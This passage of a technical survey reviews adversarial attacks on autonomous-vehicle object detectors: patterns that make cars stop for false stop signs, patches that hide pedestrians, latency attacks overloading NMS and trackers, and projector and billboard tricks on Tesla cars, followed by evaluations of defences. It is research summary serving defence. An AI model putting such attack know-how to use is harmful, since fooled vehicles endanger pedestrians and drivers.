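| Two, standing | Flower | 26.3 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Two, standing | Tuned flower | 25.8 | 8.3 | 0 |
| Two, walking | Plain | 13.0 | 4.6 | 1 |
| Two, walking | Flower | 23.0 | 0.9 | 3 |
| Two, walking | Tuned flower | 22.3 | 1.6 | 5 |

Only walking pairs stopped the car, and even with the tuned flower they did so in only half of the runs. Walking pairs stopped the car in 19 of 70 runs, counting additional runs in which only one of the two wore a half-pattern. Standing pairs stopped it in none of 70 runs, and single pedestrians in none of 60. This is strong evidence that movement matters. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues suggest that walking kept the pattern in view for longer, so repeated cues slowed the car before it reached the junction.

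The number of false detections did not predict what the car would do. Standing pairs in the tuned shirts caused more stop-sign reports than walking pairs (25.8 against 22.3) but never made the car stop. The agent also reported six stop signs per run when there were no pedestrians and no stop sign, apparently because it is cautious at junctions.

The evidence that the tuning mattered is much weaker. The car stopped five times with the tuned flower and three times with the plain one, a difference that chance could easily explain (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.65). A half-pattern stopped the car three times when it was on the left pedestrian and twice when it was on the right, whether tuned or plain. In all four conditions, the plain flower caused slightly more stop-sign reports than the tuned one. These figures suggest that most of the effect came from the flower's natural resemblance to a stop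 sign, although Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues conclude that the attack transferred from YOLOv5 to SimLingo. They acknowledge that the plain flower was surprisingly effective.

The tuned shirts and the plain flower shirts also made the agent report pedestrians less often. It mentioned the walking pair 4.6 times per run when they wore plain shirts, 1.6 times when they wore the tuned shirts and 0.9 times when they wore the plain flower shirts. These counts come from the agent's text, so they are only a rough measure of whether it would have avoided the pedestrians.

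The main difference from this attack is that a fixed background patch cannot follow the car, so it passes out of view as the car drives by, as the pattern on the standing pedestrians did. The false stop sign appeared on the pattern itself, so the experiment did not test whether a patch can affect detections elsewhere in the image.

A poster can, however, be much larger than a T-shirt, and a fixed pattern might stop this agent if it is large enough. In preliminary checks by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, the car stopped when the tuned flower replaced the face of an ordinary stop sign, and again when they enlarged a pedestrian until the flower was as big as a sign. They don't report the number of runs. An attacker can also move a background patch, given something to carry it. In an earlier attack they describe, a drone carried printed patches through the air, and the drone under attack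 lost track of the person it was following and followed the patches instead.

### Slowing the system with false boxes

Even if the tracker and planner discard every false object, processing them takes time. *Overload* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains that NMS removes low-scoring boxes and then calculates the overlap of each pair that remains. With n boxes, there are up to n(n − 1) / 2 pairs, so a hundred boxes make 4,950 pairs and 20,000 boxes make about 200 million. A delay attack therefore tries to raise as many candidate boxes as possible above the confidence threshold, mostly in the background, where the smaller boundary margin makes false objects easier to create.

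The idea developed from attacks with other goals. *Daedalus* (2019) shrank the predicted boxes until they overlapped too little for NMS to delete them, leaving a dense mass of false detections. Its main version altered the whole image, but *Daedalus* also demonstrated the attack with printed posters. *Phantom Sponges* used a faint, universal change to the whole image to overload NMS while preserving the real detections. *Overload* also altered the whole image, but computed a separate change for each image.

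*Overload* reports results for two small YOLOv5 models on a Jetson NX, a compact computer for robots and vehicles. The larger model can output at most 25,200 objects per image, and the attack created more than 20,000 false ones in each of over 90% of images. Processing took roughly 213 milliseconds, about 13 times the usual 16.4. A car at 50 km/h travels about 3 m in that time, compared with 0.23 m normally.

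SlowTrack (2024) also perturbs the whole image, but it targets the tracker as well. Each false object can start a track that remains for many frames, so the tracker must match more and more objects. On one Jetson computer, the average number of tracks rose from 20.5 to 1,677.7, and tracking time rose from 3.27 to 139.90 milliseconds. In SlowTrack's original tests, tracking became 453.8 times slower on average, but the whole camera system became only 28.4 times slower.

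Gu and colleagues explain the gap with a simple formula. If a stage normally takes a fraction f of the total time and an attack makes it A times slower, the whole system becomes

1 + f(A − 1)

times slower, provided the stages run one after another. The two SlowTrack averages would fit a tracker that normally takes about 6% of the total time. In a system that normally needs 50 milliseconds and must finish within 100, such a tracker would have to become almost 18 times slower before the system missed its deadline.

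SlowTrack caused crashes in about 95% of simulated drives, compared with about 30% for earlier attacks. Delay may not explain all of these crashes. In the Jetson test, a standard measure of tracking accuracy also fell from 57.19 to 1.08, so the car would have had a badly wrong picture of the traffic even without the delay. *Can't Slow me Down*, which develops adversarial training against delay attacks, likewise notes that these attacks reduce accuracy as well as speed.

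### EVADE and the limits of delay attacks

A system with a powerful processor may handle thousands of extra boxes without missing a deadline. In *Latency NMS Attacks*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2025) developed EVADE, a framework for testing how practical these attacks are. They examined four attacks with public code (Daedalus, Overload, *Phantom Sponges* and a successor to it) and concluded that they are "just fantasy" in their current form.

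According to Gu and colleagues, the EVADE tests covered seven hardware platforms, 15 YOLO models and three datasets. The attacks did not transfer to other YOLO versions, or even to other sizes of the same version, so an attacker would need to know exactly which model the system uses. The universal changes from *Phantom Sponges* and its successor also failed on new datasets, even when the original and new datasets both showed road scenes. All four attacks still worked after the model was converted to another file format, and Overload also worked on models with reduced numerical precision.

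Hardware was the other obstacle. Monteuuis and colleagues measured how long NMS took with different numbers of artificial boxes and compared the times with limits of 100 to 500 milliseconds. On a graphics processor, NMS stayed within those limits for any number of boxes the models could produce. On an ordinary processor, the result depended on the model. YOLOv5 passes up to 25,000 boxes to NMS, enough to cause a two-second delay, while YOLOv8 passes at most 8,000, which kept the delay under half a second.

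This does not necessarily contradict the 13-fold slowdown that *Overload* reports, because 213 milliseconds is within a 500-millisecond limit, but a car that needs each result within 100 milliseconds would miss its deadline. Gu and colleagues also point out that Monteuuis and colleagues did not time every attack on every platform. The other main measure Monteuuis and colleagues used, the number of boxes left after NMS, cannot show how many boxes NMS had to compare, since the software keeps no more than 300 by default.

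*Groundswell* (2026), a newer attack that Gu and colleagues describe, also shows that a large number of boxes may add little delay to a fast system. The attack increased the boxes entering NMS from 101 to about 19,000, but total processing time rose only from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds. Under attack, the detector found just 18% of the objects it had detected without it. In a car, those misses would probably be more dangerous than the extra 26 milliseconds.

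The strongest evidence of long delays in physical tests comes from projectors. In *Investigating Physical Latency Attacks Against Camera-Based Perception* (2025), Muller, Song and colleagues projected patterns into the scene and caused delays of up to 8.1 seconds. Monteuuis and colleagues did not test this attack because its code was not public. SlowPerception (2024), another projector attack, caused an average delay of 2.5 seconds, and 97% of its simulated drives ended in a collision. These attacks show that patterns in the surroundings can slow a camera system, but a projector can light up a large area and is harder to deploy than a poster.

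Detectors without NMS, such as YOLO26, avoid one source of delay, but attacks can still slow the tracker. TrackFlood, another whole-image attack in the survey, hardly changed the running time of three such detectors but gave the tracker many more objects to match. When pixel values changed by up to 8 out of 255, the system with one common tracker became 1.09 to 1.47 times slower and missed no 33-millisecond deadlines. With changes of up to 32 and a different tracker, the system became as much as 13.54 times slower and missed every deadline.

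Most of this evidence concerns changes to the whole image, so it says little about how much delay a small background patch could cause.

### Tests on commercial products

Attacks that succeed on research models often fail on commercial cars. Wang and colleagues put patches from three published hiding attacks on stop signs and speed-limit signs, then drove past them in four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They computed the patches on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN because the cars' software was secret. Of 30 combinations of attack, source model, car and sign, 28 never succeeded. The other two hid a stop sign from the same car in all three attempts. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% on models not used to compute the patch.

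Fooling a detector is easier with a patch on the sign itself than with one elsewhere in the scene, so these failures cast doubt on whether a background patch computed on a public detector would hide a pedestrian from a commercial car. But the two consistent successes show that individual products can be vulnerable.

In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) made a Tesla Model X's Autopilot system brake by projecting a human figure onto the road in front of the car. They also made the Tesla stop in the middle of the road by inserting a stop sign into an advertisement on a digital billboard. They report that showing the sign for 0.125 seconds was enough. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)*, which summarises an article in *Wired*, instead gives 0.42 seconds for the Tesla and 0.125 seconds for the Mobileye 630, a driver-assistance device. Both times are short enough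 to show that checking several frames did not protect these systems.

The projections were recognisable pictures of people and signs, and making them required no gradients or access to the model. The test is therefore evidence of how a car may react to a false pedestrian, but not of how well a background patch can create one. Nassi and colleagues believe that Tesla followed a "better safe than sorry" policy and reacted to the camera even when radar and ultrasonic sensors detected nothing, which would mean those sensors gave no protection against false pedestrians. The tests used hardware from 2020 or earlier, and current cars may respond differently.

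Ordinary surroundings can cause similar errors without an attacker. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes a Tesla that mistook a Burger King sign for a stop sign and the moon for a yellow traffic light. It also shows a research detector reporting the people on a billboard as pedestrians. In its own experiment, a printed advertisement with a hidden road sign made a Mobileye 630 PRO report the sign as real. The advertisement hangs beside the road, much like a background patch, but the false object was a traffic sign on the advertisement itself.

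A limited news search found no confirmed case of anyone using a background patch against a deployed detector outside a test. The closest recent report involved a pattern on the target rather than in the background. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) reports that Bill Swearingen and the media company Donut Media drove a patterned car past a Flock surveillance camera. Swearingen said the pattern was effective, but the report gives no detection figures for the drive.

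The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots* (2026) describes how repeated black-and-white stripes in the surroundings can make a vehicle misjudge how far away an obstacle is. The stripes affect distance estimates instead of detection. This was also a research result, not an incident on the road.

When Nassi, Nassi and colleagues (2020) first described their projections, they wrote that such attacks had not yet appeared in the wild. The lack of confirmed cases since then is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because if a car brakes for no visible reason, investigators may blame an ordinary software error and never examine the posters along the road.

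## Tests of defences

A defence against background patches should stop them from hiding pedestrians and from causing false detections. None of the studies below tested a defence against both. The best results cover only hiding. One training method nearly halved the average damage from a corner patch, and two systems guarantee protection of some objects against any single patch of limited size.

### Limiting the influence of the surroundings

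Saha and colleagues used 1 × 1 filters to block the influence of distant pixels, but this greatly reduced accuracy on clean images. Their main defence, Grad-Defense, keeps the network's structure and penalises the influence of pixels outside each object's box during training. Pixels inside the box are not penalised, so large objects keep a large field of view.

The method first measures how strongly each position in an intermediate layer affects a detection:

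βᵢⱼ = Σₖ |∂y / ∂Aᵢⱼₖ|

Here y is the detection's confidence, and Aᵢⱼₖ is the activation in channel k at position (i, j) of the sixteenth layer. Dividing βᵢⱼ by its sum over all positions gives β̂ᵢⱼ, that position's share of the total influence. The extra training loss is

L = −Σ β̂ᵢⱼ, summed over the positions inside the box.

If 70% of the influence comes from inside the box, the loss is −0.7. It reaches its minimum of −1 when positions outside the box have no influence.

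The table compares Grad-Defense with other ways of training YOLOv2. The tests use universal patches in the top-left corner, with new patches made for the Grad-Defense detector.

| Training method | mAP, clean | mAP, patch | Person AP, clean | Person AP, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 76.85 | 56.24 | 75.41 | 65.20 |
| Grad-Defense | 76.09 | 64.84 | 74.12 | 67.05 |
| Out-of-context images | 65.67 | 60.35 | 66.02 | 64.26 |
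| Penalty on pixel gradients | 65.80 | 48.97 | 58.32 | 46.45 |
| Adversarial training, 30 steps | 70.47 | 50.47 | 68.89 | 53.05 |
| Adversarial training, 2,000 steps | 64.01 | 41.55 | 69.16 | 57.16 |

Grad-Defense reduced the patch's effect on mAP from 20.6 points to 11.3 and lowered mAP on clean images by less than a point. The benefit for people was much smaller, with person AP under attack less than two points higher than with normal training. Patches computed separately for each image left more room for improvement, and against these the defence raised person AP from 59.87 to 63.32.

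One reason the patch still works may be that the penalty acts on derivatives measured on training images. A tuned patch can push the network into a state it never reached in training, where outside positions may have more influence.

Saha and colleagues made out-of-context training images by cutting an object out of one photograph and pasting it at the same place in another, so that the surroundings no longer helped to predict the object. The patch lowered the mAP of a detector trained on these images by only 5.3 points. But this detector was 11 points worse than the normally trained one on clean images, and slightly worse at finding people under attack. A small drop under attack is therefore not enough to show that a defence is useful.

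Grad-Defense probably does little against a false pedestrian on the patch itself, because the patch lies inside the false bounding box, where the penalty doesn't apply. It might weaken a patch that creates a pedestrian elsewhere, as Mirsky's did. Saha and colleagues tested neither case.

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Person Detection Against Adversarial Patch Attack by using Universal Defensive Frame*, retested Grad-Defense with patches on people. The defence raised AP from 18.80 to 37.27 against the patch by Thys and colleagues, and it also helped against two patches designed for clothing. The gains are unexpected because these patches lie inside the person's box. Yu and colleagues probably computed the patches on the normal detector, so some of the improvement may be due to the patches transferring poorly to the retrained one.

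Their own defence is a trained border, 80 pixels wide, that goes around every image and brings the detector's output for an attacked image closer to its output for the clean one. The border uses distant influence as a background patch does, but to make people easier to detect. It raised YOLOv2's AP against the same patch from 18.80 to 51.96. When the attacker tuned the patch with the border in place, AP was 44.49. A later test on another detector, described below, gave a much worse result.

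### Finding the patch

A system that can locate a patch can raise an alarm or blank out that part of the image, whether the patch hides people or causes false detections of them. Braunegg and colleagues tested how well a detector could locate patches in the APRICOT photographs of printed creation patches. They pasted patches into COCO images, trained a Faster R-CNN detector to find them, and ran it on photographs of 54 of the printed patches. The table gives its AP for patches at an IoU threshold of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 100.

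| Patches pasted into the training images | Detector also trained on ordinary objects | Detector trained on patches only |
|---|---|---|
| Attack patches at full strength | 94.3 | 73.9 |
| Attack patches of varying strength | 93.7 | 61.5 |
| Random noise | 93.6 | 47.8 |

A detector trained on pasted patches also found printed ones, even though printing and photography had changed their appearance. Training on squares and circles of random noise worked almost as well as training on real attack patches, provided the detector also learned to recognise ordinary objects. This suggests that the detector had probably learned to look for bright colours, strong texture and simple shapes rather than anything specific to an attack. Its most confident false alarms were mostly colourful, highly textured objects, which are common in a shopping street. It might therefore miss a patch that blends into its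 surroundings.

Braunegg and colleagues also tried methods that need no examples of attacks. Two examine the detector's output, which contained 4,428 reported objects, 273 of them caused by a patch. One method flags an object whose internal features are unusual for its class. The other repeatedly runs the last stage of classification with half of the features switched off at random, and flags the object if the label keeps changing. Both distinguished many of the false objects from the rest, and Braunegg and colleagues considered the second particularly effective. Neither can help against a suppression attack, because a hidden pedestrian leaves no detection to examine.

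A third method looks for patches in the image itself. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses small squares of an image and then reconstructs them. Because the network is trained only on ordinary photographs, it reconstructs patches poorly, so a large reconstruction error suggests a patch. This could in principle work for both kinds of attack, but foliage also caused large errors.

None of these tests included an attacker who knew about the defence. Saha and colleagues ran such a test with their corner patches, which hide objects. They trained a classifier to recognise images containing a patch, and it flagged 98.27% of the attacked images. When they designed new patches to evade the classifier, it flagged only 5.54%. The new patches were nearly as harmful as the old ones, reducing the detector's mAP to 57.66, compared with 56.24 for the old patches.

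Blurring the image gave a similar result. A slight blur raised mAP under attack from 56.24 to 71.53, but patches designed to account for the blur lowered it to 53.25. Success against existing patches is therefore weak evidence that a filter will stop an attacker who knows about it. A defender could retrain the classifier on the new patches, and the attacker could respond again, but Saha and colleagues did not test either step.

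Wang and colleagues tested two defences against creation attacks from the road surface. The attacks were AdvPoster, the single graffiti-like poster, and AdvRoad, which generates posters that look like road. The first defence is a small network that finds the poster and masks it before detection. The second trains the detector for two more passes through the data, with posters added to the training images. The table gives the share of attempts in which a detector with an R50 backbone reported a false vehicle within 2 m of the poster's centre. The first two columns are for BEVDet.

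| Poster | No defence | Poster masked | Detector trained on posters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPoster | 91.0% | 19.7% | Under 2% |
| AdvRoad | 62.6% | 32.4% | About 20% |

AdvPoster was the stronger attack without a defence, but AdvRoad was stronger against either defence. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the variety of AdvRoad's posters and their resemblance to real road. The result under 2% is limited evidence for the defence, since the detector was tested on the same poster it had trained on. An attacker could tune a new AdvPoster against the retrained detector. Wang and colleagues don't report the retrained detector's accuracy on real vehicles, so it is unknown whether this defence reduces it.

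### Training on attacks

Adversarial training generates attacks while the detector is learning and trains it to give the right answer despite them. It is one of the most widely used defences for image classifiers. In the only test here with patches away from the objects, however, both of Saha and colleagues' adversarially trained detectors had a lower mAP than the normal one, with and without a patch (see the first table). The detector trained on patches generated with 2,000 steps per patch took almost six days to train and had the lowest mAP under attack. Later methods reduce this burden by training with attacks that are fainter or take less computation.

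*Can't Slow me Down*, by Wang and colleagues, uses faint changes concentrated on the background. The defence, called Underload, targets attacks that create thousands of false boxes to slow the detector down. It relies on the finding that false objects are easier to create in the background than on real objects. The training objective is

min over θ of E[L(θ, x + M · δ)]

where θ stands for the network's parameters, x is a training image and L is the usual detection loss. The change δ is one that increases the objectness loss as much as possible within a small limit. The mask M is 0 on the protected part of each object and 1 elsewhere, so most of the change falls on the background. Wang and colleagues adjust the mask's size according to how many boxes the device can process in time. On PASCAL VOC, protection was best when the masked area was about 0.9 times the size of the object.

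The table shows mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 for a small YOLOv5 model, first with normal training and then with Underload.

| Dataset | No attack | *Phantom Sponges* attack | *Overload* attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 73.3 → 68.9 | 7.5 → 61.3 | 4.5 → 53.3 |
| COCO | 51.3 → 43.6 | 8.8 → 36.9 | 7.9 → 36.7 |
| BDD (street scenes) | 50.7 → 34.6 | 7.6 → 25.1 | 4.7 → 26.5 |

Underload also raised the frame rate under attack on a Jetson Orin NX from 13 to 43 frames per second, enough to keep up with a camera that records 30.

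On street scenes, the defence lowered the detector's mAP by almost a third even without an attack. A car using it would detect objects less accurately on every journey to protect against a rare event. A detector without NMS may protect against delay with less loss of accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that the running time of DETR and a faster successor, RT-DETR, hardly changed as the number of objects in the image grew from 0 to 100.

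All the attacks in these tests were faint changes to the whole image, and Underload's training images contained no visible patches. The results are good evidence that Underload defends against one kind of creation attack, but they do not show whether it would stop a poster from causing a false pedestrian detection or hiding a real pedestrian.

*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trains a network on images that combine patches with faint changes to the whole image. Each object has a 50% chance of receiving a patch at a random place inside its box. The method divides the patch into 64 squares and keeps the half with the largest gradients, where changes affect the loss most. The faint changes alter pixel values by up to 4 steps out of 255. The same gradient calculation updates both the attack and the network, so training takes about as long as normal.

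PBCAT was compared with 12 other defences on Faster R-CNN, using attacks adapted to each defence. The table gives the AP for detecting people with a selection of these defences. The first two columns use INRIA photographs, and the last two use computer-generated people in clothes covered with an attack pattern.

| Defence | No attack | Patch by Thys and colleagues | AdvTexture clothing | AdvCaT clothing |
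|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Border by Yu and colleagues | 69.1 | 19.3 | 2.2 | 5.8 |
| Jedi, which finds and removes patches | 92.3 | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Training on faint whole-image changes | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

PBCAT gave the best protection against all three attacks and lowered the score on clean photographs by less than a point. Against the patch, the border did worse than no defence, although Yu and colleagues had reported that it raised Faster R-CNN's AP from 49.21 to 59.41 against an informed attacker. The two studies trained and attacked the border separately, so differences in their settings may explain part of the disagreement.

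PBCAT helped some detectors much more than others. Against the patch by Thys and colleagues, it raised the AP of DN-DETR, a transformer, from 2.4 to 56.3, but raised the AP of FCOS, a one-stage detector, only from 53.9 to 58.0.

These patches and patterns were all on people, so the results give little direct evidence about background patches. There is some reason to expect the training to help against them, because the faint changes it uses also cover the background and account for most of the protection. Training with patches alone gave an AP of 35.4 against the patch by Thys and colleagues, slightly below that of the undefended detector. Adding the faint changes raised the AP to 72.8. But the detector learned to resist strong changes only inside objects' bounding boxes, and a visible background patch makes strong changes outside them.

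Li and colleagues did not test creation attacks either. The 2025 benchmark *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* includes a patch that makes detectors report people who aren't there, which could be used for such a test.

### Guarantees against a single patch

An experiment can show only that a defence resisted the attacks researchers tried. *DetectorGuard* and *ObjectSeeker* instead prove that, for certain objects in a test set, no patch within stated limits can defeat the defence, even if the attacker knows exactly how it works. Both proofs cover patches over the object, close to it and far from it, but assume that the image contains only one patch.

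*DetectorGuard* adds a second network to an ordinary detector. The second network estimates objectness at every position, using features with small receptive fields. For a patch p pixels wide, a receptive field r pixels wide and features spaced s pixels apart, the number of feature positions that the patch can affect along each side is at most

(p + r − 1) / s, rounded up.

If p is 32, r is 33 and s is 8, the patch can affect at most 8 × 8 = 64 positions. An image of 416 × 416 pixels has 52 × 52 = 2,704 positions, so at least 97% of them are unaffected. If the receptive field were as wide as the image, the formula would give 56 positions per side, more than the image's 52, so the patch could affect all of them.

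The second network combines its features in ways that limit the effect of a few corrupted ones, for example by capping extreme values or taking a majority vote. DetectorGuard then compares the two outputs and raises an alert if the second network finds an object where the ordinary detector has drawn no box. For a certified object, it therefore either detects at least part of the object or raises an alert. DetectorGuard reduces accuracy on clean images by less than 1%.

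An alert warns of an attack but does not locate the undetected pedestrian, and a car still has to decide what to do. For this reason, Yu and colleagues object to defences that refuse to give an answer. According to *ObjectSeeker*, DetectorGuard's guarantee also applies to only about 30% of the objects in PASCAL VOC and 10% in COCO, even when the patch covers 1% of the image and must stay far from the objects.

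How much protection this guarantee offers depends on the detector. In a 416 × 416 image, 1% of the area is a square of about 42 × 42 pixels. In the test by Saha and colleagues, a slightly larger corner patch, 50 × 50 pixels, lowered YOLOv2's person AP by only about one point, so the guarantee covers patches that were barely dangerous to that detector. But corner patches covering less than 0.64% of the image removed most of DETR's accuracy.

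*ObjectSeeker* masks parts of the image so that some of the detector's inputs exclude the patch. It draws evenly spaced vertical and horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it covers one side and runs an ordinary detector on the other, then does the reverse. If a pedestrian stands to the left of a poster bearing the patch, covering everything to the right of a vertical line between them hides the poster and leaves the whole pedestrian visible. The patch cannot influence the detector's output for that masked image, however large the receptive field is.

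A patch far from the pedestrian is therefore an easy case for this method, as long as a line passes between the two. If the patch is on or very close to the pedestrian, the half without the patch may show only part of the person, and the detector has to recognise them from that part.

Running the detector many times produces duplicate boxes. ObjectSeeker compares the boxes from the half-images with those from the full image, removes the duplicates, and merges the rest into its final output. The comparison rule is designed to prevent an attacker from using this step to delete the only box on a certified object. With ten vertical and ten horizontal lines, the detector must process 40 half-images as well as the original, which may be too slow for a car.

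ObjectSeeker measures success by certified recall, the share of labelled objects for which the defence is guaranteed to produce a correctly labelled box covering more than a chosen fraction of the object. This is looser than the usual IoU threshold. In tests with YOLOR and a Mask R-CNN with a transformer backbone, certified recall was 10 to 40 percentage points higher than DetectorGuard's, or about two to six times as high. Accuracy on clean images fell by about 1%. The tests included VOC, COCO and KITTI street scenes.

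Certified recall can be calculated only on a labelled test set, because the certification procedure needs the true box of each object. The procedure also assumes a particular patch size and set of positions. The defence runs without this information, but it cannot show which pedestrians ahead of a car it is certain to protect. The guarantee also covers only one patch, so it does not apply to two posters on opposite sides of a street.

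Neither guarantee covers false positives, and many would probably get through, given how both systems work. DetectorGuard raises an alert when its second network finds signs of an object where the ordinary detector has drawn no box. It accepts boxes without such signs because the second network often misses real objects, so a false pedestrian created by a patch would stay in the output. ObjectSeeker keeps the boxes from the full image and can add false ones from the half-images in which the patch remains visible.
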